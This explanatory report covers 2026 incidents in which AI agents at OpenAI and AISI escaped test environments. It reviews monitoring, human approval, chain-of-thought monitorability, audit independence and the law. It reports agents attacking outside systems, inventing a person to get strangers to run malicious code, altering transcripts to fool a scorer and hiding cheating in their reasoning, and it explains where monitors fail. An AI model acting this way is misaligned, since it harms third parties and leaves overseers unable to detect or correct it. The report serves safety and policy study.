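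Two environments may also depend on the same service, such as a login system or a package server. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the company's supposedly separate workloads used one credential for the package server. The agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. The server also had internet access to fetch packages, which gave the agents a possible way out. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the outage in early July, but the server still had other features that agents could misuse.

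People also connect the two environments. A developer often has credentials for both, and an agent running on the developer's computer may be able to use them. An agent can also try to persuade someone to let its work through. The agent at AISI invented an engineer for this purpose, and it sent people files to get them, or their coding tools, to run malicious code. The second approver in a release pipeline could face similar pressure, so they need to read the change itself and not just the agent's description.

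### When development is the dangerous side

An agent that can attack other systems can do harm while it is still in development. Software teams usually accept looser rules in development because mistakes there should not hurt anyone, but that reasoning fails for such an agent. An AI company's research environment may contain its most capable and least tested models, and OpenAI's research environment had fewer safeguards than its products.

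| Safeguard | OpenAI's products | The July evaluations | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous cyber tasks | Yes | Switched off to measure the models' full abilities | The filters would have flagged the work as unsafe |
| Standard instructions and software that discourage overstepping | Yes | Lighter, generic instructions | With the product versions, the rate of attacks on out-of-scope systems could fall to under 1% of its previous level |
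| A second model that reviews risky tool calls | Available and recommended for coding agents | No | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of reasoning traces | Covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs | No | The current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in |

OpenAI had a reason to switch off the filters, which would have interfered with the test. The lack of monitoring is harder to justify, because OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning without affecting their performance.

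During its investigation, OpenAI made its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitor's good results on that same incident are weak evidence that it would catch something new. A hundredfold fall in attacks also wouldn't stop them all. If 300 of every 1,000 runs would otherwise have attacked outside systems, about three still would. Even those few could matter, because in July agents passed their discoveries on to hundreds of others.

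Keeping agents away from an organisation's own production systems does not protect anyone else's. At AISI, the isolation between the agents and the institute's systems held, and no agent tried to break through it. The agents instead targeted strangers on the internet, using access that AISI had given them so that they could download tools.

### Changes after July 2026

In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an attacker or an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. It is restricting outgoing connections from its research systems to approved destinations. High-risk workloads must have no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored copies of online material when a task needs it. They must also run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the hardware they share.

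Two independent layers limit these workloads' network connections, one around the virtual machine and one across the wider system. Suppose each layer misses one escape attempt in 100. If the misses are unrelated, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if one attempt in 200 uses a shared service that both layers allow, at least one in 200 will succeed, and the second layer only about halves the risk. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services the workloads share, and adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits.

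OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning traces whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. This reverses the approach of 27 June, when staff let the run continue. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Several of these changes were still in progress when the company described them in August.

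AISI's problem is different because its tests are meant to show what a capable attacker could do with ordinary internet access. In response to the incident, it is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and introducing the live monitoring it lacked in July. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way, which should make them less likely to look elsewhere for a solution.

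### The cost in speed and realism

Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let agents act without asking because it saves time. Separation also adds delays. If a team releases 20 changes a day and a second person spends five minutes reviewing each, the reviews take an hour and 40 minutes a day, which many companies could manage. Waiting for a reviewer does more harm during an outage, so a company may want an emergency route into production, which agents should not be able to use.

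Providers can reduce the burden of separation by making it automatic. Before Lemkin's loss, Replit's users could separate development from production, but they had to set it up themselves, and many used Replit because they lacked technical skills. Companies can also concentrate on protecting what they most need to keep. According to SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, the company now keeps more than ten years of articles where its website's agent cannot reach them, so they would survive if the agent ruined the homepage.

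The delays are much larger for a company that trains models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research environment. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI also did some of this work because of the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so the July incident does not account for all of the costs and delays.

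Test environments are hard to make realistic. Masked data may lack the odd names and damaged records that cause software to fail, and a staging site rarely has as many visitors as the live one. A temporary copy of production, like the one Replit offers before publishing, is more realistic, but it contains real customers' data and so needs protection similar to that of production itself.

Testing on a closed network could lead AISI to underestimate how dangerous a model would be in the hands of an attacker with internet access. Researchers can copy useful websites into the test network, but an obviously artificial internet may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Mythos 5 already tended to conclude, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. AISI could run most tests on a closed network and reserve internet access for the few that need it, with monitoring that can stop an agent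 before it contacts a stranger.

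## Can people and AI monitors keep up with the agents they watch?

To stop an agent before it does harm, a monitor has to pick a few harmful actions out of a huge number of harmless ones. Even an accurate monitor will then raise mostly false alarms, and somebody has to check them.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The company's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes about 334 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people.

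The share of alarms that are true is

hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, r is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. In this example the result is 0.09%, or about one alarm in 1,100. Harmless actions are so common that the workload depends almost entirely on f. Raising r from 90% to 100% would add one alarm a day, while cutting f from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the review to less than four hours.

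After the July incident at OpenAI, Küsters objected in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misconduct in a single run is different from raising useful alarms across millions of runs. OpenAI's finding that its current monitor would have caught the attack is open to this objection.

Reading a random 5% of actions would be worse, because it would take 1,667 hours a day and catch a given harmful action only 5% of the time. If ten harmful actions were scattered among the million, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If all ten came from one agent's run and the company sampled whole runs, the chance would fall back to 5%, although sampling that run would reveal all ten. Misconduct can be concentrated like this. At AISI in July, most of the unsanctioned actions came from one run.

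Sampling is more useful against an agent that keeps misbehaving. If the agent takes one harmful action every day, a reviewer who reads 5% of actions has a 51% chance of finding at least one of them within two weeks. But a clean sample is weak evidence that serious misconduct is rare. A reviewer who reads 50,000 actions and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 60 in a million are harmful. That limit is six times the rate in the example.

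### Deciding what to review

The company could rank alarms by how much damage the action might do. If the top rank contained six of the nine true alarms and 1% of the false ones, people would have 106 urgent alarms to review each day. The other three true alarms would be among about 9,900 less urgent ones, which might wait for days or never be read.

It could also have the monitor stop only irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting data that has no backup. If 10,000 of the daily actions were irreversible, including six of the harmful ones, the monitor would hold about 105 actions for a person to review. The four harmful but reversible actions would go ahead, so the company would need logs and backups to find and undo them.

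| What people review | Items a day | Hours a day | Harmful actions found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000,000 | 33,333 | 10 |
| A random 5% of actions | 50,000 | 1,667 | 0.5 |
| Every alarm | About 10,009 | 334 | 9 |
| Urgent alarms only | 106 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Flagged irreversible actions only | About 105 | 3.5 | 5.4, before they take effect |

Holding irreversible actions for review takes about as much work as reading urgent alarms and catches slightly fewer harmful actions, but it catches them in time to stop them. As in the inspection game, only a check before the action affects the choices of an agent with little to lose. All these figures depend on the assumption that reviewers never miss anything.

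### How carefully people approve

Many coding agents ask the user to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

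According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks. In each session, the study replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the reviewers in the earlier example were no more alert than the average tester, they would act on about one of the nine true alarms.

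Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and its announcement gives no figure for how often auto mode blocks safe commands. As the base-rate calculation shows, a catch rate of 89% means little without that figure.

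Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What makes approval work better

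Asking less often should help, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session. People also need a decision they can understand. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans because they want something different rather than because they noticed a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans.

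*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. Some products group related actions into a single decision or ask the user to approve a plan. Others let the agent work freely inside an isolated environment and interrupt the user only when it tries to reach something outside. Each option has a drawback. A user who approves a plan has not approved what the agent does when the plan fails, and a dangerous command is easier to overlook in a group of twenty.

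*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so companies should be wary of giving an agent more freedom because of a long record of approvals. Rules written in advance save effort but may not fit later circumstances, a problem that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) discusses.

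Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a better use of their attention, though an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides which actions to allow or block. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, which means many false alarms don't take up anyone's time. But the agent can overreach by looking for another route if the user objects to the goal and not just the method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.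 A limit like this is necessary because a check that misses 11% of dangerous commands would let through at least one of three independent attempts about 30% of the time.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. The experiment does not show that such reviews fail, because it tested people who were busy coding. A reviewer whose only job is to examine a few high-stakes changes, with time to investigate each one, might do much better.

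### What reasoning traces reveal

If a model does badly on a test, its answers alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back. A reasoning trace could show which, but only if it reflects what led the model to those answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested how often models' reasoning traces disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to the questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A monitor that relied on the traces would have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

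Using a hint takes little thought, however, so a model has no need to write about it. Harder tasks may require a model to write out its reasoning, which a monitor can then read, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They called this a "fragile opportunity" because new training methods or model designs could remove the need for written reasoning or make it less informative.

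Later measurements support both parts of their argument. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests in which a monitor model examines what another model wrote or did and answers a question about that other model's behaviour. It found that longer reasoning traces make models easier to monitor, and that monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

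When OpenAI ran the tests on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, however, monitors generally did worse than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even when they could see both the trace and the actions. Astra wrote shorter traces and more often left them empty or nearly empty. In one health test, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra gave a reason in the trace that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, and monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra overall. A deployer should therefore have the monitor compare all the available evidence instead of relying on the trace.

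Models can also do increasingly long tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) estimated the length of task that a model can complete this way half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length had doubled roughly every year for six years, reaching just over 3 minutes with GPT-5.5. The paper's median forecast was more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. In September 2026, AISI measured 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The two measurements used different questions, and AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, Astra may be able to plan fairly complicated misconduct without writing the plan down.

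A related measure, controllability, is the share of traces in which a model follows an instruction about how to write them, such as using only lower-case letters. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot control its trace will struggle to disguise it. As recently as March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 followed such instructions in only 0.3% of long traces. In traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, the figure was 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra sometimes succeeded in tests that told the models to avoid detection, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better in some of them.

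The trend is not limited to OpenAI. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns and that Google DeepMind calls its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, more challenging to monitor than earlier ones, though its traces remain legible. They propose that developers regularly report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the traces and relevant details of the model's design
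- how readable the traces are
- how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning
- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses
- how much the traces improve on monitoring actions alone

None of the three companies reports all five, but at least one company has reported each of them. Most of the results come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat. Many deployers also see only a summary of the trace. During AISI's evaluation of Astra, up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

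### Why punishing bad thoughts can hide them

Training a model not to mention cheating in its traces can teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 training attempts and mentions it in 90 of the traces. If the developer penalises every trace that mentions cheating, those 90 attempts score lower, while the ten silent ones keep their full reward. Training then makes both silent cheating and honest success more likely. On tasks too hard to complete honestly, only silent cheating still scores well, so the agent keeps cheating after the monitor has stopped raising alarms.

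In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model with strong penalties for showing an intent to cheat in its reasoning trace. The model learned to hide its intent and still cheated at a significant rate. It is safer to fix the grader so that it doesn't reward cheating, whatever the trace contains, and to use the traces only for detection.

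OpenAI now aims to avoid strong training pressure on traces, but this may not be enough to keep them informative. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, yet Astra's control over them increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models can both increase this control. Better initial training and some design changes also let a model do more without a trace. The researchers consider these measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

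### OpenAI's commitments after July 2026

The missed warnings of May to July showed that accurate alarms don't help if nobody acts on them, so OpenAI's new rules cover the response to alarms as well as the monitoring. The company requires trace monitoring in training and evaluation, and has extended it to all internal work in which Astra-class models use tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), similar monitoring covers customers' use of Astra with tools and takes significant computing power.

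OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The company is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and tools to stop all evaluations of one kind at once. It wants severe problems to eventually trigger a fully autonomous shutdown.

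If staff used both 30-minute periods in full, an agent acting once a second could take 3,600 actions before they stopped it. They could interrupt an intrusion that lasts for days, like the one at Hugging Face, but not a single rapid deletion. Staff can also only respond this quickly if severe alerts are rare. A person who spends 30 minutes on each alert can handle 16 in an eight-hour shift. If a monitor wrongly gave its most severe rating to one in 1,000 actions, a million actions a day would produce 1,000 false alerts. The company would need about 21 people on every shift to handle them, even if they were spread evenly through the day. At one in 100,000, there would be ten false alerts a day.

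OpenAI has also said it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models also behave well in new situations. The September system card did not specify the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to it. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity, which might work even when the trace is empty.

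### Who checks the checker?

A company that doubts its monitor can add another one, but two monitors that make the same mistakes are little better than one. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If their errors coincide, together they still miss 10%. For two monitors with the same miss rate p, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With ten harmful actions a day, unrelated monitors would let one through every ten days on average, and identical ones would let one through every day.

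Independence also affects false alarms. If the company reviews an action when either monitor flags it, two independent monitors produce about 19,900 false alarms a day, compared with 10,000 from one monitor. If both must flag it, there are about 100 false alarms, but the monitors catch 81% of harmful actions instead of 90%. When both monitors flag the same harmless actions, requiring them to agree saves much less review work.

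*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in each of three respects: principal, substrate and evidence. The principal is whoever controls the auditor. The substrate is the underlying model with its tools, safeguards and hosting. The evidence grade depends on whose tampering the auditor could detect.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
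|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Provider's logs, which the agent cannot alter but the operator or provider can |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | Another company's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with an outside witness, which expose later changes |
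| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared AI component, or fixed-rule checks that use separate data | Records from protected hardware, which also prevent the provider from inventing entries |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved good result can exploit the weakest one. A regulator's auditor gets 0 if it runs the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own reports, however strong its legal powers. If a company will not disclose what its auditor's system is built on, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, signs the final opinion. Under the protocol, auditors should also report their false-alarm rate alongside their detection rate where these have been measured.

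The monitor in OpenAI's published tests of Astra was GPT-5.6 Sol, so by these standards it would get at most 1 for substrate. The outside investigators of the July incident had a similar weakness because they relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

The paper's most striking results come from a mathematical model whose main inputs the researchers chose themselves. In the model, an internal team that audits an agent using a second agent from the same model family and ordinary provider logs finds and reports 5.9% of missed faults in two of the four fault types, and none in the others. An external audit with a different company's model, fixed-rule checks and protected records finds at least 77.3% in every type. To get the 5.9%, the researchers assumed that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, and that the internal team reports 60% of what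 it finds. Other plausible values give between 2.0% and 15.7%. The gap between the two audits remained in the alternatives they tried, but its size varied considerably.

The same calculations show a flaw in the grades. An internal team with an unrelated model and protected records gets only 1 because the company employs it, yet it finds at least 51.6% of the faults of each type, while an audit that scores 2 in all three respects finds as few as 45.8%. A company that cannot afford an outside firm may therefore gain more from changing its monitor's underlying model than the overall grade implies.

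The measured evidence comes from other research. Nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent judges would, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, if two monitors each missed 10% of cases, about 5% of cases would get past both. But those judges were scoring text, not auditing agents, so the correlation between monitors may be different. In an older experiment, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. Using different models should therefore help, but some cases will be hard for all of them.

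Anthropic's experiment directly compared human testers with an AI checker, auto mode. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's. Requiring both a tester and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain would have been small mostly because the testers missed so many dangerous commands, so a second checker has to be good at the job as well as different from the first.

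Companies can measure this for their own monitors by planting harmless test violations and recording which ones each monitor misses. The protocol's minimum grades for different levels of risk are also provisional until researchers run such an experiment on real audits.

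## What the law requires on logs, oversight and deception

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the American state laws on advanced AI expressly require anyone to keep an agent's log where the agent cannot alter it. The AI Act requires logs but guards mainly against malfunctions and outside attackers. California's law covers models that deceive their developers, but it does not require logs.

### Logs and oversight in the EU AI Act

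The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems. Most are intended for uses the act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.

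Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer. Each has to keep only the logs it controls, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is normally at least six months. The bias of the recruitment agent in *Visibility into AI Agents* could take years to notice, so a careful deployer would keep that agent's logs for much longer than six months.

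Under Article 21, a national authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives its reasons. A rejected job applicant can ask the deployer to explain the system's part in the decision, but these articles give the applicant no right to see the logs.

Article 12 does not specify who or what writes the log, or whether the system may change it afterwards, so an agent that automatically wrote its own log could arguably satisfy the wording. Article 15 requires security against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", but an agent that edits its own log is not a third party. A regulator could still argue that a log the agent can rewrite fails Article 12 because it is useless for identifying risks. Nobody has tested that argument, because the articles do not apply yet.

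Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer would struggle to call its oversight effective if its staff approved dangerous commands as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Article 14 does not mention systems that try to avoid being stopped.

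### Which agents the high-risk rules reach

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions and advertising. A general-purpose agent is not high-risk merely because it can do a lot of damage. The coding agents that deleted production databases at PocketOS and in Jason Lemkin's project would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses.

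A deployer can make such an agent subject to the high-risk rules by using it for a new purpose. If the online shop in the staging example used its coding agent to rank job applicants, the shop would count as the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It would then have to meet Article 12 for software it did not build and may not be able to change.

The duties were due to start for listed uses on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The high-risk rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry trade federation.

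The act covers high-risk systems that a developer puts into service for its own use. However, it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system is sold or put into service. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026 happened during testing.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover the models that agents run on. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

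The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, but the act's duties still apply to Meta.

The code's Safety and Security chapter comes much closer than the high-risk rules to assuming that AI may deceive. It lists loss of control among the risks that every signatory must assess, and names deception and evasion of human oversight as possible causes. Evaluators must reduce the risk that a model will deceive them, for example that it will deliberately do badly on a test. The chapter also counts models among possible insider threats. Signatories must protect against models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work, and the measures for this include running code in isolated environments.

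The code relies mostly on developers' own accounts. Signatories describe their procedures and test results in documents they send to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where necessary. Outside evaluators have a role, but the code does not require an independent log of each agent's actions.

It is also unclear how far the AI Act applies inside a developer's company. An introductory passage of the Act excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. A duty to report is easier to establish in that case because the intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. It would be harder to establish if the same attack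 had involved only unreleased research models.

### California's deception clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heavier duties only on those with annual revenues above $500 million. A company that only deploys an agent has no duties under it.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

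Under SB 53, a developer's framework must cover risks from internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. SB 53 therefore applies more clearly to internal use than the European rules do.

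The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report. Three involve actual harm, such as loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This deception counts only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

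The first limit is sensible, since otherwise developers would have to report the results of every successful deception test. The second excludes many cases, such as an agent that lies about a backup or hides a deleted table from its developer, because these deceptions don't make a catastrophe more likely. The clause also covers only deception of the developer. The agent at AISI that invented a German engineer deceived a stranger on GitHub, in a test run by a government body, so its deception alone would not have counted.

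It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report its incident. The evaluation tested whether agents could exploit software flaws, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. Some agents altered their own transcripts to fool an automated scorer, and others reasoned about evading security checks. But nobody was hurt, and lawyers could dispute whether the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. Other laws can still apply when a company has no duty to report. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

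A developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The period does not begin if an agent's deception keeps the developer from discovering the incident. If the July incident was reportable, its deadline depends on what counts as discovery. If the 15 days ran from 26 May, when an OpenAI team first noticed the agents' message board, the report was due on 10 June, a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If they ran from 20 July, when responders connected OpenAI's agents to that intrusion, it was due on 4 August.

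The report can be brief. It gives the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 does not require the developer to keep an activity log or attach one to the report. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that repeated an agent's false account might rely on this exception, but after the studies of 2026 it would be hard to argue that trusting the account without checking it was reasonable.

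The public sees little of this. Developers publish their frameworks and a report on each new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information (Mayer Brown, 2025). Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* gives the deadline for the first summary as 1 January 2027 and the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

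### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or when the developer's controls critically failed, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have fitted the Hugging Face intrusion better than California's does. The final version, negotiated with the governor, follows California's law much more closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

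A shorter deadline helps only if the developer has recognised the incident. At OpenAI, eight weeks passed between the first warning and the response that uncovered the intrusion, so a deadline of three days instead of 15 would have made little difference.

Illinois has gone further on inspection with a law that introduces annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Unlike a reporting duty alone, an audit allows someone outside the company to look for incidents that it missed or did not report.

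### NIST's controls and agent standards

The most detailed federal guidance comes from the standards institute NIST and is generally voluntary for private companies. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, contains much of what the AI laws leave out. One control requires organisations to protect logs from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. For systems where a failure would do severe harm, NIST recommends by default a stricter version that keeps the log on a physically different system from the one it describes. Other controls cover least privilege and separation of duties.

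Federal agencies must use the catalogue, but it was written before AI agents were common. In August 2025 NIST therefore proposed five overlays, which select and adapt controls for a particular technology. Two of them cover agents, one for single agents and the other for several working together. In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, started an initiative on agent standards. NIST also began work on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act.

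The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September 2026, would have NIST write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring their actions, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident. Guidelines on monitoring would help deployers as well as developers, whereas California's law places no duties on deployers.

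### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three larger bills that would change who inspects the developers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

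The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and CAISI could require them to maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could seek compensation without showing what the agents intended.

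In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, objected that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. But a test before deployment might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents were still being trained and tested. Whether evaluators could have intervened would depend on how the law defined internal deployment and whether they could see live runs.

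Their independence would also depend on the records they used. Under the grades in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a government evaluator is much more independent of the company than an internal team. But if the evaluator could read only logs that the company can alter, the audit as a whole would score at most 1 out of 3.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is more explicit about deception. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing. The tests would measure the likelihood of incidents including "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the models on request.

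All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

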